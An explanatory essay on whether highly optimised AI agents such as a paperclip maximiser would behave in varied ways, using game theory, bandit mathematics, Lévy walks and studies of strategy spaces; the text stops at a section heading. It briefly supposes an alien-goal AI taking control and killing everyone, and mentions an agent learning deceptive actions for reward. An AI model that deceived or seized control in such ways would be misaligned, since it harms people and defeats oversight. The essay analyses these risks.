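# Should highly optimised AI agents be expected to behave in varied and interesting ways? The arguments and the evidence from games

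## The question and the game theory it needs

An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions that best serve a goal and then takes them. Chess programs are narrow examples. Much of AI safety concerns what a far more capable optimiser would do in the wider world. One open question is whether it would behave in varied and interesting ways or find the single best way to reach its goal and repeat it for ever. The usual test case is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. To turn a large part of the universe into paperclips, it would need mining, engineering, science and perhaps warfare. People disagree about whether this activity would be interesting, though nobody expects the paperclips to be.

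Both positions appeared in an online discussion of AI safety in May 2022. The defender of variety held that any AI able to colonise space would probably be fairly interesting, because people make music and poetry partly to help them think, and a capable AI would also need to think. The AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that most maximisers would explore briefly and then exploit their best option over and over. The defender replied that boredom approximates the best solution to deciding when to look for something new, so a better optimiser would have a better form of boredom. On this view, the universe has no single dominant tactic of the kind that players of an online game may settle on. Some of the mathematics relevant to paperclip production may even be undecidable, meaning that no single procedure solves every case, and new problems would then never run out.

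The sceptic answered with games in which play has come close to perfection. Chess endgame databases list a perfect move for every position with few pieces, and for many of those moves the only explanation a human can follow is that an exhaustive search found them. The sceptic added that strong players of a game have fewer sensible strategies open to them than middling players do, a claim about the geometry of strategy space that a later section examines. In some of the fastest speedruns, which are attempts to finish a video game as quickly as possible, the character twitches on the spot until a glitch carries it to the final screen. Undecidable problems have no general solution, but the hard cases may never come up in practice, or an agent may work around them.

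The two disagreed less than this suggests. The sceptic granted that working out a speedrun can be fascinating, but only once, because the game does not change, so the best way to play it stays the same and every later run is a copy. The defender granted that a maximiser would be much duller if physics allowed a shortcut that filled space with paperclips at the speed of light. He also thought that a maximiser would have to stay intelligent if other intelligent life were common in the part of the universe it could reach. They still disagreed about how long the period of discovery lasts, and whether anything in the world keeps changing the problem once the optimiser has solved it.

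### Why the answer matters

One reason to care is that the answer affects how much the world would lose if an AI with alien goals took control of it. People who agree that such an AI would kill everyone can still disagree about what comes after. The essay *Varieties of Doom* treats the bad outcomes of AI as morally distinct from one another, and gives a separate heading to missing out on a future without death. A universe full of strange and inventive machines might likewise differ in value from a universe of identical factories. Logan Zoellner wrote a short story, *The Last Paperclip* (2022), as the strongest case he could make for an extreme version of this idea: if all that anyone asks of the future is that it be interesting, then a superintelligent AI is "aligned by definition". (He adds that he does not advocate building a paperclip maximiser.)

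That argument has two steps, and games can help with only the first. The first is that the AI's behaviour would be varied, which is partly a question about optimisation. The second is that this kind of variety would be worth having, which no measurement of chess or Go will settle. A universe could be full of complexity that no human would understand and still be very bad for humans.

The other reason is that people who want to defend against very capable optimisers need to anticipate what those optimisers will do. Preparation is much harder if equally capable optimisers can pursue the same goal in many ways than if they all converge on one strategy.

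Even if an agent converges on always doing the same thing, its behaviour could still surprise everyone the first time. An observer can predict such an agent by watching it once and expecting a repeat, or by working out the best strategy independently. Watching is not much use if the first action does the damage, and working out the strategy takes roughly as much ability as the agent has, unless the problem is easy. The pseudonymous writer Gwern similarly argues that when a laboratory's AI is improving itself, outsiders who can no longer observe the work may still predict it fairly well, but only until the system reaches superintelligence.

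### What varies, and what counts as interesting

"Diversity" covers several different things in this debate, and people sometimes offer evidence about one of them as if it settled another.

A single agent can act differently from one year to the next even if the rule that produces its actions stays the same. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, call this rule a policy. It determines what the agent does in every situation it may meet, so an agent with an unchanging policy can keep acting in new ways as long as it keeps meeting new situations. A chess program whose code hasn't changed for a year will still play games that nobody has seen before. An optimiser with a fixed best policy therefore repeats its behaviour only if its situations repeat too. A speedrun repeats exactly because the game starts from the same state every time. Whether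 a paperclip maximiser would do the same things in its ten-thousandth star system as in its first depends as much on how similar the two systems are as on the AI.

The answer also depends on how much detail we use to describe behaviour. Dismantling an icy moon and dismantling a metallic asteroid are both mining in a broad description, but an engineer doing the work would call them different trades.

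Another comparison is between equally strong agents. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on the stated goal, so there can be many optimal policies. Two paperclip maximisers could make opposite choices about which stars to use first and still finish with the same number of paperclips. The pair would be diverse even though each agent was monotonous. Conversely, every agent of a given strength might follow the same policy, and that policy might be rich.

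Both comparisons concern behavioural diversity, which is variety in what agents do. Implementation diversity is variety in how the same behaviour is produced, for instance by different program code. Gwern gives an example in an argument about detecting deception. A tabular Q-learner is a textbook program that keeps a table with one entry for each action in each situation, recording how much reward tends to follow. Given enough experience, it could learn that a deceptive action brings more reward, though it has no concept of a lie, a truth or a victim. A second program could arrive at the same action by reasoning about what its victim believes. An observer could not tell the two programs apart by their behaviour, even though their internal workings would have almost nothing in common.

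"Interesting" needs the same care. People in this debate use it in at least three senses:

- **Hard to predict.** An observer cannot say what the agent will do next.
- **Varied.** The agent does many different things, by some reasonable way of counting.
- **Worth something to a human observer.** A person would enjoy watching the behaviour, learn from it, or be glad that it exists.

Unpredictability, variety and interest are different properties. A fair coin is as hard to predict as anything with two outcomes can be, but it only ever does two things and soon becomes boring to watch. A perfect move from an endgame database is hard to predict, but most people learn nothing from it. A museum's permanent collection hardly changes, yet people go back to it for decades. Interest also depends on the observer. A mathematician may greatly enjoy work that most people would avoid.

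Whether an agent's behaviour is interesting also depends on whether the observer lives in its world or reads about it. In the comments under *The Last Paperclip*, one reader says the story convinced them that an AI with production on a galactic scale would have to be far from boring. Another suggests that Yudkowsky never meant to deny that someone could write a good story about a paperclip maximiser. On that reading, his point was about life inside such a universe, where the people are dead and the maximiser probably feels nothing. The distinction seems right whether or not Yudkowsky had it in mind, since a war can make a gripping book without being a good thing to have happened. Evidence from games is relevant to the first two senses, and to the third only so far as human spectators report what they enjoy.

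### Strategies, best responses and equilibria

Most of the evidence comes from games, and the terms used to describe it come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

In game theory, a strategy is a complete rule for playing a game. It specifies what the player does in every position that could arise, including those that never do. This is much broader than the everyday sense, in which a chess player's strategy might be to attack on the king's side. "Strategy" in game theory means the same as "policy" in the sense above, and the two words come from different research communities.

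How well a strategy does usually depends on the opponent. Here *u*(*x*, *y*) is the average payoff to a player who uses strategy *x* against an opponent who uses *y*. A best response to *y* is any *x* that maximises *u*(*x*, *y*). If the opponent never changes, we can treat the opponent as part of the environment, and finding a best response is the same task as finding an optimal policy for a fixed environment.

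Many of the games researchers study are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, so the two payoffs always add up to zero. Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum, if a chess win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Trade, arms races and most of politics are not, since both sides can gain or both can lose.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing alone. Some games have an equilibrium only if players may use mixed strategies, which choose among actions or plans at random with fixed probabilities. A strategy without randomness is a pure strategy. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a player who uses an equilibrium strategy receives at least a fixed amount on average, called the value of the game, whatever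 the opponent does. In this sense, no opponent can exploit that player. The guarantee doesn't extend to games that have three or more players or aren't zero-sum.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest familiar game that needs a mixed strategy. Ann and Ben choose at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper, and paper beats rock. With one point for a win, Ann's payoffs are as follows, and Ben's are the same with the signs reversed.

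| Ann's choice | Ben plays rock | Ben plays paper | Ben plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If Ann always plays rock, Ben's best response is paper. Ann would then prefer scissors, which would make Ben prefer rock, and so on without end.

Now suppose Ann mixes her moves, playing rock with probability *r*, paper with probability *p* and scissors with probability *s*. In the worst case for her, Ben knows these probabilities exactly. If he plays rock, he wins when Ann plays scissors and loses when she plays paper, so he averages *s* − *p* points a round. By the same reasoning, he averages *r* − *s* with paper and *p* − *r* with scissors.

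If Ann plays each option a third of the time, Ben's average payoff from each of his three options is zero. His overall average is therefore zero whether he always plays rock, follows an elaborate pattern or mixes the options in any proportions. Knowing Ann's strategy does not help him as long as he cannot predict her individual choices.

No other mixture protects her. Ben's three averages always add up to zero, since (*s* − *p*) + (*r* − *s*) + (*p* − *r*) = 0, and all three are zero only when *r*, *p* and *s* are equal. Otherwise at least one is positive, and Ben can gain by playing that option. For example, if Ann plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, Ben can play paper every round and gain an average of a quarter of a point per round.

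Ben's reply in that example never varies. Against an opponent who does not adapt, some pure strategy is always among the best responses, because the payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs of its pure strategies and cannot exceed the largest of them. An agent therefore gains nothing by randomising against a fixed opponent, or in a fixed environment that it understands. Randomising becomes valuable when an opponent observes the agent's behaviour and adapts to it.

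A player who uses the even mixture neither loses nor wins on average, even against someone who plays rock every time. To profit from that person's habit, the player has to leave the equilibrium and become exploitable too.

The even mixture is also interesting in one sense but not in others. No strategy in this game is harder to predict from round to round, but the plan itself fits into one sentence and never changes. It is also dull to watch, because an opponent's skill has no effect and a champion and a small child would both average zero against it.

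### Cycles, ladders and self-play

A relation is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Running speed is transitive. When a game is transitive too, one number per player is enough to predict who will win, which is the idea behind chess ratings. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategies beat one another in a circle, so the game is non-transitive. No set of ratings can describe this, because paper would need a higher rating than rock, scissors a higher one than paper, and rock a higher one than scissors. In a non-transitive game, the best strategy depends on what the opponent plays.

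When strategies form a ladder, a player who reaches the top has no reason to use the lower ones. But each strategy in a circle is the right choice against some opponent, and a population of players can keep several in use. Many real games contain both ladders and circles, in proportions that depend on the level of play.

Whether strategies form a ranking or a cycle also affects how machines learn. Many of the strongest game-playing programs learn by self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. The program adjusts its policy toward whatever would have done better, then faces the improved version. This works well when strategies can be ranked from worst to best, since anything that beats the previous version is an improvement. It can fail completely when strategies beat each other in a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always switches to the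 best response to its latest version will go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its predecessor every time without getting any better.

One remedy is to train an agent against all its past versions instead of only the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always plays the best response to all past play will, over many rounds, use each option about a third of the time. These frequencies approach the equilibrium, even though each choice is a pure strategy.

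The same mistake occurs outside games. One reader of *The Last Paperclip* commented that self-copying probes would obviously start to evolve and that a new cycle of life would follow. Someone replied that evolution doesn't guarantee this. It requires copying, heritable variation and selection, each within certain limits. Outside those limits, the probes may stay in one form, die out, or cycle endlessly through the same forms, as in rock-paper-scissors. A population in such a cycle changes constantly but does nothing new after the first full cycle.

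## Why a maximiser stops exploring

In two 2009 essays, Yudkowsky argued that maximisers would end up repeating themselves. In one, he listed sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human qualities whose loss would harm the future most. In the other, *Value is Fragile*, he imagined a mind with almost every human value except boredom. Such a mind would find one highly optimised experience and replay it forever.

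The argument depends on the difference between instrumental values, which an agent holds because they help it get something else, and terminal values, which it holds for their own sake. Boredom probably began as instrumental, since ancestors who tired of an exhausted berry patch found new ones. But people evolved a dislike of repetition rather than a way to calculate when exploring is useful, so they now seek novelty even when it brings them nothing else, much as they enjoy sex while using contraception. The psychologists Wilson, Daw and Cohen similarly suggest that information-seeking is so basic to learning that it may have acquired a value of its own, and that people may have come to associate uninformative behaviour with boredom.

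A paperclip maximiser has no such history. Yudkowsky expected it to spend some resources looking for better ways to harvest matter and make paperclips, and to use the best known method for everything else. The search would take a large share of resources early on, because an improvement found early can be used for the rest of time. That share would shrink as improvements became harder to find. In the discussion afterwards, he gave an evolved alien species a medium chance of having the human kind of boredom, and a paperclip maximiser a low chance.

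He meant a particular kind of repetition. People don't mind that the laws of physics are the same every day, or that breathing is monotonous. At the other extreme, a scientist doesn't tire of learning from evidence in general. People want novelty somewhere between these extremes, and it has to teach them something. Changing the colours in a video game level doesn't make it new. By this standard, a maximiser that dismantled a billion slightly different asteroids with one method would be doing the same thing a billion times.

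### How fast exploration fades

The multi-armed bandit is the standard mathematical model of the choice between exploring and exploiting. An agent faces several slot machines, called arms, each of which wins with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know. The agent learns about an arm only by pulling it. Pulling a poor arm wastes a turn, but an agent that never tries some of the arms may miss the best one.

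In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower limit on how much exploring a good learner has to do. Their bound applies to learners that do well whatever the win rates turn out to be, which excludes an agent that always pulls the same arm and happens to be lucky. (The precise condition is that the learner's expected loss, compared with always pulling the best arm, grows more slowly than any positive power of the number of pulls.) Over a long run of *T* pulls, such a learner must pull a worse arm at least about

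ln *T* / *D*

times on average. Here *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two arms, which measures how quickly their results reveal that they differ. If the worse arm wins with probability *p* and the best with probability *q*, then

*D* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

This is a rough derivation of the logarithm. After *n* pulls, the probability that an arm with win rate *q* has produced results typical of the lower rate *p* is about *e*^(−*nD*). Wrongly rejecting the best arm loses the learner a number of wins proportional to *T*, so it has to reduce the probability of this mistake to about 1/*T*. Setting *e*^(−*nD*) equal to 1/*T* gives *n* = ln *T* / *D*.

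Suppose the best arm wins 60% of the time and the other 50%. Then *D* is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.0204. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the formula gives about 680 pulls of the worse arm in a million. For a billion pulls it gives about 1,000. Playing a thousand times as long increases exploration by only about half, and the worse arm's share of all pulls falls from about 7 in 10,000 to about one in a million. The table shows the same calculation for other arms, each compared with the same best arm.

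| Win rate of the worse arm | *D* | Pulls of it in a million | Pulls of it in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.0811 | 170 | 260 |
| 0.50 | 0.0204 | 680 | 1,000 |
| 0.59 | 0.00021 | 66,500 | 100,000 |

These figures are approximate because the bound is exact only in the limit of very long runs, but they support Yudkowsky's description quite well. Exploration never stops entirely in this model, because the logarithm keeps growing, but it becomes very rare. With win rates of 0.6 and 0.5, each doubling of the total number of pulls adds only about 34 pulls of the worse arm.

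The last row shows a partial exception. A learner takes much longer to tell apart two arms that are nearly equally good, and loses little in the meantime. If those arms stand for very different activities, an efficient agent could keep alternating between them for a long time. If the arms are exactly equally good, the agent never has a reason to prefer one, as solved games illustrate well.

### When there is nothing left to learn

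Suppose the agent has finished exploring and knows exactly how its world works. The usual model is a finite Markov decision process, in which the world has a finite number of states and the agent has a finite number of actions in each. The current state and action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. The agent multiplies each reward by a discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, once for every step it has to wait for it.

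Let *V*(*s*) be the most that an agent starting in state *s* can expect to collect. It satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

*V*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′) ],

where *r* is the immediate reward, *P* is the probability of moving to state *s*′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Since *γ* is less than 1, repeatedly substituting any first guess into the right-hand side shrinks the error every time, so the equation has exactly one solution. An agent that always takes an action achieving the maximum can't do better. To follow this rule it needs only the current state. It doesn't need a record of the past, a clock or a source of randomness. Every problem of this kind therefore has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and never changes.

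An agent with such a policy can still behave in new ways while it keeps meeting new states. If each action always has the same result in a given state, an agent with a fixed policy in a finite world must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat the same loop forever. But the return may take as many steps as the world has states, which may be too long to matter in practice. A world fully described by 300 yes-or-no facts has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

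When two actions are equally good, an agent can take either one, or choose between them at random, and still be optimal. The result also assumes that the agent can tell which state it is in. If two situations look identical but call for different actions, the agent may do better by randomising. And a rival that adapts to the agent's behaviour isn't a fixed part of the environment, so the reasoning from rock-paper-scissors applies instead.

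Even without the assumption of a known world, ideal exploration follows a fixed rule. An agent that is still learning can count its beliefs as part of the state, and the optimal policy then specifies what to try next for every set of beliefs it might hold. Yudkowsky imagined a conscious chess program that finds every game fresh until it can inspect its own workings and sees the same routine running over and over. He offered this as a small nightmare, not a forecast, and concluded that nobody should want novelty at that level, any more than in breathing.

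### How long the search lasts

One persistent critic in the comments on Yudkowsky's essays thought he had chosen an unfair example. The critic argued that boredom is useful to any system that searches, because getting stuck in a repeated action often stops agents from reaching their goals. An agent that has to do science, develop technology and build spaceships will therefore learn to avoid getting stuck. In the critic's view, Yudkowsky's maximiser stops exploring only because it has nothing left to find, and an efficient searcher will keep moving on while most of the space of possibilities remains unexplored.

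The critic gave the example of a gold-mining agent, which would never tire of digging holes but would tire of unprofitable research. Yudkowsky could accept this, because an agent that abandons research and then digs forever is the future he was warning about. He replied that the mathematics of exploration and exploitation does not produce anything like human boredom, and the bandit results support him. An efficient learner moves on when it expects to find something better elsewhere, but a bored person may move on from the best option available.

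The critic's stronger point was that exploration might last for most of the history that anyone would care about, because expanding through a galaxy requires experiments on an enormous scale. Under the Lai-Robbins formula, whether exploration is a brief opening phase or nearly everything depends on how many serious options there are and how much time the agent has. Suppose a learner faces a thousand arms that win 50% of the time and one that wins 60%. It must explore each of the thousand separately, which takes about a million pulls out of a billion, or 0.1% of the total. With a million inferior arms, the formula gives slightly more than a billion pulls, so the learner would spend the whole run exploring.

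But a bandit's arms are unrelated, so an agent learns nothing about one by pulling another. Real options share the same physics and chemistry, so an engineer who understands why one alloy cracks can reject thousands of others without casting them. Yudkowsky similarly noted in passing that abstract thinking may be more efficient than exploring by trial. A highly capable agent would presumably be better at this than people are, so its search would be shorter than the number of options suggests, though nobody knows by how much. Trial may still be the most efficient way to answer some questions about nature, and the critic's position is most plausible for those.

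### Lévy flights

To support his claim about boredom, the defender of variety in the 2022 discussion said that fruit flies and the coast guard both search by Lévy flights because these are mathematically optimal. In a Lévy flight, the searcher picks a random direction, travels in a straight line for a random distance, then picks again. (Physicists call it a Lévy walk when the searcher moves at a finite speed.) Most moves are short, but the probability of a long move falls only as a power of its length *ℓ* (as 1/*ℓ*² in the inverse-square version), so the searcher occasionally travels very far.

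The claim that inverse-square walks are optimal goes back to a 1999 paper by the physicist G. M. Viswanathan and colleagues, who considered sparse, randomly scattered targets that reappear in the same place after being found. Levernier, Textor and colleagues reanalysed the model in *Inverse square Lévy walks are not optimal search strategies for d≥2* (2020) and found that the claim holds in one dimension but fails in two or more.

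On a line where targets have density *ρ*, an inverse-square walker finds them at a rate that scales as *ρ*^0.5. If the probability of a move of length *ℓ* falls as 1/*ℓ*^1.5 or 1/*ℓ*^2.5 instead, the rate scales as *ρ*^0.75. With one target per million units of length, and ignoring constant factors, the inverse-square walker finds targets about thirty times faster, and its advantage grows without limit as targets become scarcer. In two or more dimensions, however, the rate is proportional to *ρ* whatever the exponent, so choosing a good exponent changes the rate only by a constant factor. Levernier and colleagues found in simulations that the best exponent can be almost anything, depending on details such as how far from the last target the searcher starts again.

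*Lévy walkers inside spherical shells with absorbing boundaries* (Caramês, Matos and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the 1999 paper, responds to Levernier and colleagues. It studies a walker in the space between two circles or spheres. The inner one represents the target that the searcher has just found, and the outer one represents all the other targets. Inverse-square walks are optimal in the limit where the walker starts right beside the inner boundary, its smallest steps are even shorter than its distance from that boundary, and the outer boundary is very far away. So close to the walker, the inner boundary is effectively flat, which reduces the problem to the one-dimensional one. Levernier and colleagues had already identified this regime as an exception, so the two groups disagree less about the mathematics than about its relevance. Caramês and colleagues consider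 this limit the most important case in practice.

Inverse-square walks also have an advantage when the searcher doesn't know how large its targets are. Guinard and Korman proved in *Intermittent Inverse-Square Lévy Walks are Optimal for Finding Targets of All Sizes* (2020) that these walks find sparse targets of any size and shape very efficiently in a finite two-dimensional area, even if the searcher can detect targets only intermittently. Lévy walks with any other exponent do badly on either large targets or small ones when detection is intermittent.

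These models give little support to the idea that a maximiser would keep exploring. Their searchers have no map and no record of where they have been, and Levernier and colleagues note that even a short-term memory can change which exponent is best. An AI looking for ore would have telescopes and a catalogue. The asteroids it dismantled wouldn't reappear either, and when a searcher can find each target only once, the best walk in the model is a straight line in any number of dimensions, which has no variety at all. Even where the inverse-square walk is best, the walker follows one fixed rule for ever, so although its path is hard to predict, one stretch is statistically much like another.

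The evidence from flies doesn't prove the point either. Levernier and colleagues accept that animals may move in patterns like these, but not that natural selection favoured the patterns for their efficiency. The distribution of prey could produce them instead.

### Environments that keep changing

In all the bandits so far, the best arm stays the best. If win rates drift, old information goes out of date and the learner has to keep checking the arms. Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi worked out in 2014 how much reward the learner loses as a result. They let the average payoffs change in any pattern, subject to a limit *V* on the total change over *T* rounds, and compared the learner with an imaginary player who always knows which arm is currently best. In the worst case, for a given number of arms, the smallest loss any learner can guarantee grows as *V*^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3).

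If the total change *V* stays fixed while *T* grows, the loss per round still shrinks towards zero, though much more slowly than in an unchanging bandit. If the world keeps changing at a constant rate, *V* and the total loss both grow in proportion to *T*, so even the best learner keeps losing a fixed share of its possible winnings. Besbes and colleagues' method restarts at regular intervals, discarding what it has learned. When the rate of change is constant, the length of these intervals doesn't grow with *T*, so exploration doesn't decline over time.

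Some of Yudkowsky's readers had made this argument informally. One observed that animals that seem to suffer from boredom, such as parrots, dogs and humans, tend to have large brains and long lives and to face varied conditions, while spiders and sea urchins seem content to do very little. He concluded that minds that have to compete will keep changing one another's environment, so they will keep needing to learn. He thought Yudkowsky's picture fits only an AI that has already defeated every rival. His evidence from animals is weak, because he judged which ones suffer from boredom partly by how much they move around. But the bandit result supports his more general point that continual learning is worthwhile when the environment keeps changing.

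Change in the environment renews exploration only if the agent can't foresee it. An agent that knows a star will brighten by a certain amount each century can plan for that without exploring. Even renewed exploration may not lead to interesting new behaviour. A learner choosing among ten arms whose payoffs drift keeps retesting the same ten arms. It will do new things only if the environment keeps producing new tasks.

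### Learners that settle on different options

An agent can also stop exploring too early without making a mistake. The economist Michael Rothschild showed this in 1974 with a shop that doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each of two prices. The shop discounts future profits, so it won't give up profit indefinitely to learn more. Rothschild proved that the optimal policy eventually settles on one price for good, and that it has a positive probability of settling on the worse one. Two identical shops in identical markets can therefore end up charging different prices for ever, even though both behaved optimally.

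In a simplified example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two machines. One is known to win 55% of the time. The other is new, and the agent considers every win rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. A win next round is worth 90% of a win now. The agent does best to try the new machine first. If it loses, its estimate of that machine's win rate drops to one third, and the chance that the machine is better no longer makes up for the wins the agent expects to give up by trying it again. The agent goes back to the familiar machine and stays there, because playing it gives no new information about the other one. If the new machine really wins 60% of the time, four agents in ten will lose on their first try and never use it again, while some of the others will win often enough to stay with it permanently.

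More patient agents explore for longer and make this mistake less often, but in Rothschild's model any agent that discounts the future still has some chance of making it. The learners in the Lai-Robbins analysis avoid the mistake because their objective is total winnings over an unlimited run, so they keep returning to the arm that looks worse.

Luck can therefore produce variety between agents with the same goal, abilities and starting beliefs, even though each ends up doing one thing for ever. This happens only if they learn separately. If they pooled all their results, they would hold the same beliefs and make the same choice, unless options were tied. Copies of one AI spread across many star systems could stay different only if messages between them were too slow, or used too many resources, to be worth sending.

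## Why strategies narrow as players approach perfection

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, had already proposed a measurable version of the sceptic's claim that strong players have fewer sensible strategies than middling ones. It covers games people play for enjoyment, such as chess, Go and StarCraft. They argue that such games need two features to hold people's interest. Strategies must range from weak to strong, so that practice helps and experienced players usually beat beginners. Players of about the same strength must also have a choice of styles that counter one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. They expect these cycles to fade as players improve, until results at the highest level depend mostly on skill and hardly at all on style.

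"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proposes that the strategies of a game can be pictured as a solid shaped like a spinning top. Height stands for strength, and width stands for how many strategies beat one another in cycles at that strength. The solid is wide in the middle and narrow at the top. It is also narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything else. If this hypothesis is right, an agent that keeps improving at a game should pass through a stage where many styles work and then reach one where few do.

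### Nash clustering

Testing this requires a way to sort strategies by level. Czarnecki and colleagues introduced Nash clustering, which works as follows.

1. Record the result of every pairing of strategies in a table. In a turn-based game, each pair plays twice and swaps who moves first.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players may choose only from this list. The strategies that it plays with positive probability form the first cluster.
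3. Remove those strategies and find an equilibrium of what remains. This gives the second cluster.
4. Repeat until no strategies are left.

A game with five strategies illustrates the procedure. Strategy A beats all the others, R, P and S beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, and Z loses to all the others. The table gives the payoff to the strategy on the left.

| | A | R | P | S | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
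| A | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| R | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| P | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| S | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Z | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Since A beats everything else, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose A, so the first cluster is A alone. With A removed, an even mixture of R, P and S averages zero against each of the three and beats Z, so the second cluster is R, P and S, and the third is Z. The cluster sizes of 1, 3 and 1 form a small version of the spinning-top shape.

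In an idealised game, every strategy in a cluster beats every strategy in the clusters below it. Real games seldom meet this condition, but Czarnecki and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for them. If one player must choose from a higher cluster and the other from a lower one, and both mix their strategies as well as they can, the first player does not lose on average.

Suppose we add a twin of A, called B, which draws with A and beats the other four. Then it is an equilibrium for both players to choose A, for both to choose B, or for both to play any mixture of the two. The clusters depend on which equilibrium is used. Czarnecki and colleagues use the one with the highest entropy, which spreads its probability most evenly. It gives A and B half each, so the top cluster has two members. With nine twins it would have ten, and the cluster sizes would be 10, 3 and 1, which is widest at the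 top instead of the middle and so not a spinning top. They acknowledge that their rule may make the tops heavier than necessary.

However, they also delete duplicates, which are strategies with exactly the same results against every opponent in the table. B is a duplicate of A, so it is removed and the sizes return to 1, 3 and 1. This makes sense when the duplicates are accidents of sampling. But because the table contains only results, the procedure would count A and B as one strategy even if they won by entirely different methods.

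It also does not remove every twin. Suppose B only draws with Z. B's results now differ from A's, so B stays in the table. An even mixture of A and B is still an equilibrium, so the top cluster again has two members. The highest-entropy rule puts every strategy that never loses into the top cluster. A cluster can therefore be large because its members beat one another in cycles or because they all draw, and we cannot tell which from its size.

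### Very long cycles among weak strategies

The paper's main theorem concerns the wide part of the top. Czarnecki and colleagues call a game *n*-bit communicative if each player can send the other *n* bits of information through its moves while a win and a loss both remain possible. (One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) Their Theorem 1 applies to any table of wins, draws and losses among 2^*n* strategies, provided that whenever one strategy beats another, the other loses to it. It states that the game contains 2^*n* pure strategies with exactly those results.

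The proof constructs strategies that each have a number and encode it in their early moves. Each player reads the opponent's number and looks up the pair in a table that specifies who should win. The two then play to that result, with the intended loser cooperating. Since the table is arbitrary, it can arrange all 2^*n* strategies in a single cycle.

Rock-paper-scissors allows no signalling, because the first move ends the game. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough to realise any table of results among 47 strategies. In the proof for Go, each player has half the board, or 180 points, and the centre point stays empty. The players can fill their halves in any order without capturing anything, and choosing one of the 180! possible orders (180 × 179 × ... × 1) carries about 1,000 bits. At the end, Black resigns if it is supposed to lose and otherwise plays in the centre. Go therefore contains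 a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. A ten-minute game of StarCraft allows at least 36,000 bits if each player makes 60 tiny movements a second and each movement carries one bit.

No serious player would use these strategies, since they lose deliberately when an opponent signals them to. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) places them in the thick middle of the spinning top, above strategies that try to lose and far below good play. The theorem shows that games with many moves can contain enormous cycles, but it does not show that cycles disappear as play improves. A referee argued in the paper's published NeurIPS reviews that the construction seems to work in almost any game with enough moves, even one with random results, so long cycles can hardly explain what makes a game interesting.

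Czarnecki and colleagues' analysis of tic-tac-toe comes closest to a theoretical test of the narrowing. They considered only players that search a fixed number of moves ahead, and calculated how much information these players could signal through their moves. The amount fell rapidly as the search got deeper, because a player that has worked out what to do has no spare moves for signalling. The calculation covers every strategy of this type, not just a sample. But Theorem 1 gives only a minimum for the length of the longest cycle, so a falling minimum does not prove that the cycles themselves get shorter.

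### The sampled games

Even simple games have too many strategies to list. Tic-tac-toe has about 10^567 pure strategies that behave differently. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore built 2,000 playing programs for each of eight small games: tic-tac-toe, a reversed version in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, and Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. Most of the programs searched between zero and nine moves ahead, and the rest judged moves by simulating how the game might continue. Nearly half of all the programs tried to lose. Each setting came in 50 versions with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Removing duplicates left an average of about 1,000 agents per game. For a ninth game, StarCraft II, they used 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's program AlphaStar.

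In all nine games, the clusters were largest at intermediate strength and smaller at both ends. On the 3×3 Go board, the strongest clusters still had several members. Czarnecki and colleagues take this as a sign that players need some diversity of style even at the top, and they attribute it to the board's symmetries.

Some of the narrowing comes from how the agents were built. The search programs used their random seeds only where the search stopped before the end of the game. In tic-tac-toe, a program that searches nine moves ahead reaches every possible ending, so its 50 versions all play alike and count as one. A program that searches one move ahead relies on its seed in most positions, so its versions differ. The sample therefore contains fewer distinct strategies among the strongest players, whatever the game is like. Tic-tac-toe is a draw with perfect play after any of the nine opening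 moves, so a sample built to include perfect players with all nine openings could show much more variety at the top.

The referee also asked whether a table of random winners would produce the same bulge. An appendix to the paper gives a partial answer, describing games in which every strategy has a random strength, drawn from a bell curve, and every pairing adds a random advantage to one side. These games have the spinning-top shape too. A cycle can form only where the random advantages outweigh the differences in strength, which happens most easily where many strategies have similar strengths. Among 1,000 strategies drawn in this way, the best two are typically about 0.3 standard deviations apart, while neighbours near the average are about 0.0025 apart. The bulge, though real, may therefore reflect only the large number of average strategies and have little to do with Go or chess in particular.

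In StarCraft, each AlphaStar agent trained to beat earlier ones, so the earliest agents lose to nearly everyone even though none of them tried to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues accept that the shape describes AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft itself. In its summary of the reviews, NeurIPS called their paper "borderline" and accepted it for its novel perspective.

### How much variety a learner needs on the way up

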